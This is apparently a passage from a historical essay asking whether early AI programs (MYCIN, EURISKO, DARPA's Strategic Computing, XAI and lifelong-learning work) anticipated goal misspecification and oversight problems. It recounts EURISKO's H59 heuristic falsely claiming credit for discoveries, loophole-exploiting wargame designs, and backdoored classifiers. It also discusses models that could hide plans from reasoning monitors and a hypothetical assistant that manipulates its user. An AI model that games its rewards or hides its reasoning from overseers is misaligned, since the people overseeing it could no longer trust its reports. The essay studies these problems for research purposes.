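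The designers wanted the program to cure infections without harming patients (U). The goal they wrote down was to cure infections in patients who are neither pregnant nor allergic (R). The trace is good evidence that the program followed R, but it is no evidence that R matches U, because a condition that nobody wrote down doesn't appear in the trace.

The trace can still help here. A doctor who knows about methotrexate might notice that the program hasn't asked about other medicines. Adding one condition to the rules would then close the gap, which is much easier than retraining a neural network. But this only works if the person reading the trace already knows what the rules leave out.

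An engineer in the 1980s would have called this missing knowledge, but in an expert system it's hard to tell missing knowledge from a wrong goal. The invented program doesn't separately state that the patient should stay healthy, so it can't use that goal to work out that a drug is dangerous. MYCIN had the same problem with its rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed out that the rule didn't include the reason for it, that the drug discolors growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to accept stained teeth to save a child's life if no other drug will work, but a program that has only the rule can't make that judgment.

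DARPA's battle management system would have had the same problem on a larger scale. It was going to simulate possible courses of action and explain how attractive each outcome was by criteria such as protecting friendly forces, damaging the enemy and respecting the rules of engagement. An admiral could read an accurate explanation of why one option ranked highest and never learn that the builders had left out the risk of starting a wider war. DARPA gave those criteria only as examples, so the builders might have added that risk. But in its description of the system, DARPA gave figures for rules and processing speed and did not explain how anyone would find out that a criterion was missing.

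People who did not write a program's rules can expose an incomplete goal by judging its advice against their own standards. MYCIN's developers arranged such a test in 1979. Eight specialists reviewed treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which ones came from the program. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. The test could reveal a missing consideration only if it mattered in one of the ten cases.

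### The heuristic that took the credit

Unlike MYCIN, EURISKO wrote some of its own rules, so it could pick up a goal that nobody had given it. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 as a program that would discover useful concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, for discovering more. In *EURISKO* (1983), he describes the program's use in eight fields, from number theory to chip design.

EURISKO kept a record for each concept and each heuristic, divided into slots. One slot rated the item's worth on a scale up to 1,000, and the rating rose and fell with how useful the item had been. Another slot named the item's creator. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* explains that every creator slot read "Lenat" at the start, but that more and more of them named a heuristic as the program ran.

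One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. This is specification gaming in the strict sense, because Lenat wanted heuristics that lead to discoveries (U), the program rewarded heuristics credited with discoveries (R), and H59 scored high only on R.

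The repair was hard because EURISKO's rules could modify any of its code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

EURISKO's most famous result is a less clear example. Lenat used the program to design fleets for a science-fiction wargame with over a hundred pages of rules, and he won the American tournament in 1981 and 1982. In 1981 most opponents brought about 20 huge ships, while Lenat brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armored. In 1982, after the rules changed, most of his ships were fast and unarmored. Some of the program's designs exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten,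 so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was enough for the ship to fight as before.

Whether this was gaming depends on whose intentions count. Lenat wanted to win and did, but the organizers wanted a contest between plausible navies, and they rewrote the rules. Lenat conceded that most of what the program found was about the contest's rules and might have little application to real ships. A navy that used such a simulator to choose its ships would have bought designs that exploited the simulator's loopholes.

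Lenat supervised EURISKO closely. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through its results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%. One person could still read most of what it produced. Lenat was more relaxed about controlling the program while it ran. He could switch off the computer, but one of his design principles was that "the user can request but never demand". A keyboard interruption went onto the program's task list with a high priority, and EURISKO dealt with it promptly only out of what Lenat called courtesy.

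Lenat thanks the Office of Naval Research, ARPA (DARPA's earlier name) and Xerox for financial support. The US government therefore helped pay for one of the earliest documented cases of specification gaming. But this funding is weak evidence that anyone in government was looking for such cases. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA supplied most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, so one would expect a Stanford AI paper to acknowledge DARPA whatever its subject. Lenat presented H59 as a strange bug and discussed it for one paragraph before returning to chip design.

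### Warnings from outside the programs

The best-known critics of Strategic Computing were Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET, the DARPA network that grew into the internet. Their critique appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted a later version. Suchman co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* forty years after the *Bulletin* article.

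DARPA had promised machines that could adapt to enemy behavior nobody had foreseen. Ornstein and colleagues replied that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only in a limited range of situations. They also saw that the plan gave machines a part in military decisions, beyond adding computing power. In the situations DARPA had in mind, neither people nor machines could be reliable, so shifting decisions between them would not help. They attributed the plan's promises partly to "unwarranted optimism", in a passage that Salisbury quotes with approval.

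This is a strong argument about reliability, but it only touches on wrong goals. Smith's own paper, *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), went further. He argued that a proof of correctness can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. His example was the American early-warning radar in Greenland, which reported a massive missile attack in October 1960 after detecting the rising moon. Nothing in the radar was broken, but its designers had not thought of the moon. Russell and colleagues drew the same distinction between verification and validity in 2016.

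A British article of the period, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, probably takes its title from the same incident. It describes how expert systems work, mentions a project on welfare entitlements, and warns that overrating such systems could be "exceedingly dangerous".

A decade later, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, stated the problem of wrong goals outright in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. They imagined telling a software agent to free up disk space, which it did by deleting irreplaceable files. They asked how to define harm formally, how an agent could avoid it without endless computation, how it should settle conflicts between doing its task and avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

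Part of their answer was to give the agent's planning program two new kinds of instruction. The first sets conditions that the agent must never disturb, for example that every file either exists or has a backup. The second sets conditions that it may disturb if it restores them before it finishes. The planner then looks for a plan that achieves the goal within those limits, such as copying the files to tape before deleting them.

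The method protects only what somebody has thought to list, so it would not have saved the patient on methotrexate. But it treats a stated goal as an incomplete account of what the user wants, which neither DARPA's planners nor MYCIN's rules did. Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", and they called their paper a call to arms. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded seven years later in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*.

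Grants from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation funded most of Weld and Etzioni's research on planning in these years, so public money very likely supported this paper too. Those were general research grants, and Strategic Computing had already ended.

### How the programs explained their failures

In 1985 Saul Amarel took over the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing. He doubted that its general-purpose AI was feasible because he thought systems built for one task would not transfer to others. A vision system that could steer a vehicle, for instance, would be no use in a factory. Salisbury reports that by the end of the decade managers had drafted a plan for a second phase that merged "machine intelligence" into "software". They never released it, and by 1990 the AI goals had disappeared. Speech recognition and language understanding did much better and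 found commercial uses.

Later insiders agree with Amarel. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) concede that the driverless vehicle and the pilot's assistant did not succeed, and they describe narrow AI systems as fragile and prone to sudden, catastrophic failure. They use the word "alignment", but to mean keeping a system's beliefs consistent with one another.

The diagnosis of brittleness was probably right. A system has to be fairly competent before a wrong goal becomes its main defect. When a vehicle can't find the road, its builders can't tell whether it has the right destination. This is the best excuse for the programs, but EURISKO shows that it is incomplete. EURISKO was weak by later standards and still found a way to cheat, because it searched hard for whatever raised a score.

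In Japan, the problem was the program's target. By 1992 the Fifth Generation researchers had built parallel machines that made more than 100 million inferences per second, the low end of the planners' target range. But hardly anyone wanted to buy them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap.

### Applying the four tests

| | Named a wrong goal? | Funded work on it? | Could the method expose one? | Later use in alignment |
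|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | Nearly, on rules of engagement | No, but it funded explanation | Rule traces alone could not | None clear |
| MYCIN | No | Health grants paid for explanation and evaluation | Blind review could, within ten cases | Indirect at most |
| EURISKO | Yes, as a bug | Partly with government money, but not on purpose | Yes, by accident | As a cautionary tale |
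| Ornstein and colleagues | Smith did, as a wrong specification | No | They offered arguments, not tests | None clear |
| Weld and Etzioni | Yes | Very likely, through general grants | Yes, for harms the user lists | A reply in 2001 |

On this evidence, none of the three state programs anticipated goal misspecification. The Fifth Generation and Alvey focused on inference speed and industrial competition, though Alvey funded so many projects that one of them may well be an exception. EURISKO has been remembered the longest. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg retell the story of its credit-taking heuristic in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The story is a useful example, but no one adopted EURISKO as a method.

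The strongest evidence for neglect is that Lenat's paper, partly funded by DARPA, came out in the same year as DARPA's plan, in the leading journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The plan called for a battle management system that would revise its own rules after every phase of an engagement, based on the results. It also called for pilots' assistants that would automatically share some of what they had learned, so a rule like H59 could have spread from one aircraft to the next. Lenat had found that a program that rewrites its own rules needs a way of scoring results that it can't change, but DARPA's descriptions of the two systems don't mention one.

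## Was explainable AI research into oversight?

Explainable AI research was partly research into oversight. DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program funded explanations that would help soldiers and analysts decide when to rely on a machine, and its managers did not describe a machine that works well toward the wrong goal. But a few of its researchers tested whether people could find a hidden flaw in a system that seemed to work, and anyone who oversees a capable AI system has to find such flaws.

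### What DARPA asked for

DARPA conceived the program in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective whose authors include both program managers. DARPA's solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, followed in August 2016 and attributed the difficulty of explaining AI partly to the field's success. Early systems could print a trace of their inferences, but they were too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Learning systems worked better but were much harder to understand. DARPA wanted techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the next generation of AI.

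Trusting a machine "appropriately" includes rejecting its advice when the advice is wrong, so the stated aim included catching errors. For example, DARPA expected intelligence analysts to use explanations to filter out false alarms.

DARPA came close to identifying goal misgeneralization when it described the job of an operator who tests autonomous systems. It noted that operating conditions often differ from the original design specifications, and that the military would want to use these systems on missions nobody had anticipated. A wrongly learned goal becomes apparent under those conditions. But DARPA concluded only that operators would need explanations to decide when to use a system, and did not suggest that the system might competently pursue a goal other than the intended one.

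The day after the solicitation came out, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, briefed bidders on six questions that users would want to ask a machine: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it and how they can correct an error. None of these questions is directly about what the machine is trying to achieve. The answer to "Why did you do that?" might reveal the goal, but a user who asks "When do you succeed?" assumes that the machine already has the same definition of success.

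Correcting errors comes last in Gunning's list of measures, as "extra credit", but this is only weak evidence that DARPA thought it unimportant. DARPA explained in the solicitation that the list ran roughly from easy to hard, starting with explaining a single decision and ending with letting users find and fix mistakes. It warned that fixing mistakes "would be beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques".

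Gunning expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. If all eleven teams ran for four years at those rates, they would have cost between $35 million and $88 million in total. Even the low estimate is about $9 million a year, compared with the $1.19 million Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2015. The program was therefore big enough to have shaped oversight research if DARPA had wanted it to.

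### How the systems produced explanations

DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Deep neural networks tended to be the most accurate and the hardest to explain, while people could easily follow a decision tree that made more mistakes. DARPA wanted to give future developers a range of options, and it suggested three approaches:

- Deep explanation means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it also produces an explanation. A developer might train a second network to write a sentence about each output, much as other networks write captions for photographs.
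- Interpretable models are systems that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or diagrams of causes and effects.
- Model induction leaves the original system alone and experiments on it. To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "wolf", a program blanks out different patches, records how the output changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation.

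The teams combined these approaches in different ways, as Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe:

| Team | Method | What the user saw | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks made of separate modules, or with a second network to explain them | Explanations that take account of the user's beliefs | Driving, strategy games, questions about images |
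| Charles River Analytics | Adding and removing concepts to learn what causes an output | A narrative of causes | Pedestrian detection, Atari games |
| UCLA | Graphs that break scenes and plans into parts | Parts, causes and the value placed on outcomes | Video, simulated robots and cars |
| Oregon State | Programs in which trained networks make the choices | Tools for acceptance testing | Strategy games |
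| PARC | A model of human cognition on top of neural networks | Maps that divide a flight into explainable segments | Simulated drones |
| Carnegie Mellon | Reinforcement learning with understandable policies | Descriptions of behavior and of the training data behind it | Games, driving, service robots |
| SRI International | Networks that give more weight to some parts of an image | Answers with visual evidence | Questions about images and films |
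| Raytheon BBN | Labels for individual neurons | Statements, highlighted images, similar cases and rejected alternatives | Questions about images |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic | Diagrams that users can correct | Activities in video |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that imitate deep networks | Heat maps and clusters of topics | Social media, news, images |
| Rutgers | Choosing the most instructive training examples | The examples themselves | Images and text |

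A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. William Clancey, who had pointed out that MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out the reason for the rule, co-wrote one of that team's essays. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluations, in which people did a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and an ordinary system that could not produce them.

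PARC's team came closest to asking about goals. It thought explanations should convey what information a system uses, whether it understands how things work, and what its goals are. An operator who learns a drone's goal might notice that it is the wrong one. But in Gunning and Aha's account, the team's concern was getting people and machines to agree on the terms they use, which is a useful aim for oversight but not a warning about wrong goals.

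### An explanation can please people without being true

An explanation can meet any one of three standards without meeting the others. It satisfies users if they find it clear and helpful. It is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. It helps with oversight if someone can use it to catch a system pursuing the wrong goal.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) includes a slide in which a system identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and explains that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. If a second network wrote that explanation after learning from descriptions of birds, it may have reported what downy woodpeckers look like, even if the classifier relied on the tree bark in the background. The expert system MYCIN could not mislead in this way, because it printed the same rules that it ran.

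DARPA accepted this risk. Under model induction, it invited techniques that would use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. A rationalization may still help someone use a system that works, but it is a poor way to find out whether it works for the right reasons.

None of the program's main measures directly assessed faithfulness, though the test of users' predictions partly made up for this. If an explanation helps people predict what a system will do in new situations, it probably contains something true about the system. But the new situations have to differ enough from the ones people have already seen. People who watched the coin-collecting agent from the CNAS paper could have predicted its behavior while the coin stayed in its usual place, but not after it was moved.

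The best-known test of faithfulness came from outside these evaluations. Many teams used saliency maps, which color the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output most. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues checked whether such maps depended on the model at all. They replaced one network's learned values with random ones and trained another on images with shuffled labels. A faithful map should look very different after either change, because neither network could recognize the objects. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) recount in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that some techniques still produced the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, and they looked sensible because objects have edges.

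Other techniques passed, including Grad-CAM, which Raytheon BBN's team used. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and people can still misread it. Olson and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps alone could lead people to wrong conclusions about why a game-playing agent acted as it did.

Charles River Analytics had a better approach to faithfulness. Its system added or removed a concept, such as an object in a scene, and measured the effect on the output. If removing the tree bark changed "woodpecker" to "crow", the user would know that the bark mattered, even if a convincing written explanation cited the bird's red spot.

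### Could people find the flaw?

Olson and colleagues ran the study most like an oversight test. Two of them, Fuxin Li and Weng-Keen Wong, were on Oregon State's XAI team. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each of two agents playing Space Invaders, one of which could not see the position of its own ship. Both agents destroyed all the enemies and avoided all the bullets, so participants could not recognize the flawed one by its results. They guessed which agent was malfunctioning, studied ten explanations for each agent, and guessed again.

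Each explanation was a pair of pictures with the differences highlighted. The first was a real moment in the game. The second was a similar moment in which the agent would have acted differently. Half of the participants saw second pictures that a neural network had generated, in three steps:

1. The network compressed the real picture into a short code.
2. It shifted the part of the code that reflected the agent's choice until a different action became likely.
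3. It turned the new code back into a picture.

The other participants saw the closest match from a store of 25 million real game pictures. The ship never moved in the pictures generated for the flawed agent, because the ship's position didn't affect what the agent did.

| Participants who picked the flawed agent | Generated pictures | Closest real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| After the videos alone | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
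| After the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The improvement from 17 to 27 is large. The fall from 19 to 14 could easily be chance, but the real pictures clearly didn't help much. They often differed from the original in so many ways that people could not tell which difference mattered. Of the group that saw generated pictures, 60% also worked out what was wrong with the agent, which none of them had managed from the videos. Yet all 60 participants said the explanations were useful. If the researchers had measured only satisfaction, they could not have distinguished the method that worked from the one that didn't.

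The flaw in this study was in perception, and the participants knew that one of the agents was faulty. The same method might also expose a wrong goal in the coin-collecting agent, since moving the coin would not change what the agent did. But a generator that had only seen coins beside the right-hand wall would probably move the coin and the wall together, so the explanation would not show which of them the agent was pursuing. Someone would have to train the generator on pictures with the coin elsewhere, which requires already suspecting that the agent might not be pursuing the coin.

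Other researchers had worked on explaining goals directly. Olson and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues that picks examples of a robot's behavior to teach people its reward function, the formula that scores its actions. Huang's co-authors included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who were on Berkeley's XAI team. The method could help a user notice that the designers wrote down the wrong objective. It would help less with goal misgeneralization, because it assumes that the robot is pursuing the reward function it received.

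Oregon State's researchers also asked how people could check an agent that is better than they are. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), co-written by the team's leader, Alan Fern, describes an agent that plays a complex strategy game by building a tree of possible actions and the situations it expects to follow. The whole tree was hard to judge, but a person could check whether the action on one branch would really lead to the predicted situation. AI experts and developers found flaws in the agent's model of the game this way. In related studies at Oregon State, people found more of an agent's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false alarms, when they followed a structured review like the ones soldiers hold after an exercise.

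This is research on scalable oversight, since it divides work that is too difficult to check into steps that people can check. It is a case study, so we can't tell from it how many flaws the experts missed. It came out in 2021, five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made scalable oversight a research topic, so it contributed to the field but did not anticipate it.

Explanations did less well in a study of 280 online workers. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues asked the workers to predict how a system would answer questions about images. DARPA helped fund the study, and one author, Devi Parikh, was on Raytheon BBN's XAI team. Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some workers got feedback on their first 50 predictions. Some saw an explanation, such as a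 Grad-CAM map or the system's confidence in its top five answers.

Without feedback, workers were right 63% of the time about whether the system would answer correctly. Always guessing that it would answer correctly would have scored 58%. Feedback raised the workers' score to about 76%. When they had to predict the exact answer, feedback raised their score from 21% to 51%. The explanations made no significant difference to scores on either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

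Seeing 50 examples of what the system did therefore helped more than seeing purported explanations of its behavior. This result counts against the explanations of 2018 and somewhat supports ordinary testing. But the feedback and the test used the same question and the same kind of images. Such feedback can't reveal a goal that affects behavior only in untested situations, where a good explanation would be most useful.

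### More trust, fewer errors caught

Explanations can improve people's decisions while making them worse overseers. Take an invented example in which a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a user accepts or rejects each one:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 19 |
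| Errors caught | 5 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 5 = 75 | 78 + 1 = 79 |

With explanations, the user accepts 97 recommendations instead of 85 and misses almost every error. An evaluator who counted correct decisions would still report that explanations helped. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 80 correct decisions, more than the user makes with or without explanations.

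Whether the explanations help overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Without explanations, the user rejects 10 right recommendations and accepts 15 wrong ones, for a total harm of 10 + 15*k*. With explanations, the total is 2 + 19*k*. The explanations do more harm than good when 2 + 19*k* > 10 + 15*k*, that is, when *k* is greater than 2. *k* is probably less than 2 for film suggestions, but it is far greater for military targets.

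Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied 1,626 people who judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. The team was not one of DARPA's eleven teams, but it included Daniel Weld, who had co-written *The First Law of Robotics* in 1994. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. When people saw explanations, they accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

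Bansal and colleagues also looked at earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Explanations may have helped there largely because they led people to defer to the AI. That deference is a problem for oversight, which is meant to catch the cases where the AI is wrong.

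### What the managers concluded

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 did the experiments unsupervised, many of them online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. DARPA deserves credit for requiring such studies, because researchers who develop explanation methods often don't test them on people, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in an article on its survey of the field.

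Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual cases. But they improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

Turek's claim that explanations help most when the AI is wrong seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that people often did worse with explanations in those cases. Both may be right about the systems they studied, since Olson's generated pictures exposed a flaw, while Bansal's highlighted words supported the AI's answer. But Turek's summary gives no figures for the claim, whereas Bansal and colleagues measured the effect directly. Until someone shows which kinds of explanation help with which errors, it is safer to assume that a persuasive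 explanation makes a wrong answer harder to catch.

Some teams changed or tested the system as well as informing the user. Berkeley's "guided zoom" technique compared the parts of an image that led to a classification with the evidence the classifier had used in training, then corrected the answer if necessary. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Berkeley also built a self-driving system that took written advice from people and changed its driving accordingly. Turek reported that this improved safety, and that it raised trust significantly more than explanations alone.

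Carnegie Mellon's work on poisoned classifiers has the most in common with alignment research. An attacker can train a classifier to work normally except when an image contains a trigger, such as a patch of a certain color, which makes it give a wrong answer. Ordinary tests won't reveal this because they don't contain the trigger. The team built a tool that alters images until the classifier changes its answer. A person can then look for a likely trigger in the alterations and test it. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The team worked with TrojAI, a program on such attacks run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

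A poisoned classifier is like a system with a wrongly learned goal in that both pass every test where the right and wrong behavior coincide. To detect either, an overseer has to search for situations where the two behaviors differ. The team was looking for sabotage rather than an accident of training, so it did not name the alignment problem, but its method could also expose a wrongly learned goal.

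The argument that DARPA funded the wrong remedy is therefore too harsh on these teams, but it applies better to the program's main measures. Those measures rewarded explanations that improved users' understanding, performance and trust, and most of the evaluations could not have revealed that a system had the wrong goal. Turek used the word "alignment" in the second half of the same slides, but for a subject separate from explanation, a proposal to measure how closely a decision-maker's choices in hard cases match those of reference decision-makers.

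### Network dissection and its successors

Some of the program's research looked inside neural networks, as interpretability researchers do now. Network dissection is the clearest example. Antonio Torralba of MIT was on Raytheon BBN's team, and Gunning presented the method as part of the program in November 2017. It gives individual neurons a label:

1. The researchers collect images in which people have outlined and named objects, materials and colors.
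2. They run the images through the network and mark the areas where a given neuron responds most strongly.
3. For each concept, they compare the neuron's area *A* with the area *B* that people outlined. The score is the area in both divided by the area in either, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.
4. If the best score is high enough, the neuron gets the name of that concept.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to 100 squares of an image and a lamp covers 80, with 60 squares in common. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 squares, so the overlap score is 60/120, or 0.5. If the score stays that high across many images, the neuron is very probably a lamp detector. This test is more objective than asking users whether an explanation makes sense.

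David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT released their paper on network dissection in April 2017, a month before DARPA's XAI program began. The program then helped to pay for a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues applied the method to networks that generate images. This let them test whether the neurons that matched trees caused the network to draw them. When they switched those neurons off, the trees disappeared from the pictures.

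Bau later co-wrote a 2022 study that located individual facts inside a GPT language model and edited them. Bau's continued work on the same question is therefore part of the link between XAI and today's interpretability research. Gunning's slides also show an "audit trail", a drawing of the most strongly active path through a network to one output. Later researchers studied such paths in much more detail under the name "circuits", although the resemblance alone doesn't show that they got the idea from DARPA.

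This is a real contribution, and DARPA now lists interpretability among the subjects of AI Forge. But knowing what a neuron detects is not enough to know what a system is pursuing. Even if a network's neurons for coins and walls were labeled perfectly, the labels alone would not show which of the two it was running toward. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so later researchers often looked for meaningful combinations of neurons instead.

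### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers rely heavily on this kind of explanation, which the XAI teams did not have. A person or another model can read the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A bad plan is often easier to spot there than in the finished work.

Visible reasoning has one advantage over the sentence about the woodpecker, because the model uses the text to work out its answer, whereas a second network writes the woodpecker sentence after the classifier has finished. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of the real reasoning, though not necessarily all of it. A model may also learn to write reasoning that its overseers approve of.

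This method of oversight is fragile. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its steps gives overseers little to read, and a model that can control its written reasoning can leave a bad plan out of it. Faithfulness, which DARPA did not measure directly in 2017, has become one of the main practical problems in overseeing AI.

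## Does contextual adaptation address goal misgeneralization?

A machine that adapts well to new situations can still carry the wrong goal into them. Adaptation corrects the goal only if the machine gets accurate feedback after its situation changes, acts on that feedback, and hasn't already done something irreversible. Researchers in DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program supplied the feedback in their main tests, so they learned how well their systems adapted but not what the systems would pursue without feedback. A later program, SAIL-ON, came closer to testing for goal misgeneralization, though DARPA intended it to study surprises of every kind.

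### What DARPA wanted from the third wave

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, launched the $2 billion AI Next campaign in September 2018. In the announcement, he said that existing machines' training had to cover "every eventuality", which was "ultimately impossible". DARPA wanted machines that would recognize a new situation and adapt to it.

Walker recognized that training can't cover every situation, which leaves the machine's behavior in the remaining situations unsettled. That is only part of the problem. He was worried about a machine that couldn't handle those situations, but in goal misgeneralization the machine handles them competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

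Six months later, in his written testimony to the Senate, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) counted more than 24 programs that were moving beyond machine learning toward "contextual reasoning". He hoped machines would function "more as colleagues than as tools". He also admitted that "the failure modes of AI technologies are poorly understood" and promised research on them. Competently pursuing the wrong goal would have been one such failure mode, but Highnam's examples were inputs that fool a system, corrupted training data and cyber attacks.

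Four programs show what DARPA funded under this plan. Two of them, on lifelong learning and assurance, began in 2017, before the campaign was named.

### Lifelong learning and common sense

Most learning systems stop learning once deployed. Hava Siegelmann, the first manager of Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), pointed out that extending one to a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it. According to DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), L2M systems would keep learning during use, within "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override". DARPA also asked for ways to monitor a system's behavior, restrict how far it could adapt and intervene when necessary.

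Lenat had reached a similar conclusion with EURISKO, when he prevented the program from modifying a small layer of its code. Fixed limits like this restrict the harm that a wrong goal can do, but they don't correct the goal.

The solicitation followed in May. Wright (2017) told computer scientists in *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement* that its aim was "substantially more capable systems" that continually improve from experience. By October 2021 the teams had results, which they presented at the DARPA workshop *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021).

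One team, led by HRL Laboratories, trained a system on six simulated driving tasks. The tasks varied in vehicle (car or motorcycle), weather and light, and two required driving in the opposite lane. HRL arranged the tasks in two ways, which it called condensed and dispersed. The dispersed arrangement switched between tasks more often.

| Measure | Target | Condensed | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
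| Keeping old skills | Above 0 | −0.24 | −2.09 |
| Old tasks helping with new ones | Above 1 | 12.08 | 10.74 |
| New tasks helping with old ones | Above 1 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Performance against a single-task expert | Above 1 | 2.51 | 1.84 |
| Efficient use of experience | Above 1 | 11.52 | 6.13 |

In its final report, HRL Laboratories (2022) described the overarching goal as a general-purpose system that continually improves its performance. HRL's system met every target except the first, so it learned new tasks efficiently but lost some of its old skills. HRL also listed a measure of how safely a system adapts, called "learn burn", but included no figure for it in the table of results.

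HRL's controller received a label for the current task and a reward, a number that scored its driving. SRI International's team, which used the strategy game StarCraft II, made its tests harder by not telling its system which task it faced or when tasks changed. But the system still received rewards, which differed between tasks. A vehicle has adapted well if it changes lanes because the reward now favors the other lane, but the test doesn't show where it would drive if the reward stopped.

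*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), a paper on the measures, reports trade-offs across five case studies, including one between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones and another between learning from little experience and learning robustly. If the second trade-off is general, systems that adapt quickly may be less reliable when conditions change again.

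Highnam's testimony describes the two parts of Machine Common Sense, which began in October 2018. In the first, researchers would build models that learned about objects, places and agents (beings that act on intentions) the way small children do. DARPA would use milestones from developmental psychology to measure whether a model could predict events, learn from experience and solve problems. In the second, researchers would build a store of everyday knowledge from the web and test it on questions from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a private research institute.

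The work on agents might help a machine understand people's intentions and work out what its users want, but the machine could still pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user, Alice, met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant knows that Alice prefers video calls, but it has learned the goal of booking restaurants, so it uses its knowledge of her to persuade her to go. Such an assistant could do very well on a test of common sense despite having the wrong goal.

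### Novelty and assurance

DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) is the solicitation closest to goal misgeneralization. DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates "implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. It complained that AI researchers relied on huge amounts of data in which the rules and, "most important", the "environment, goals, or context" never changed. It also objected that researchers usually invented the surprises they tested their systems on.

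DARPA therefore divided the work:

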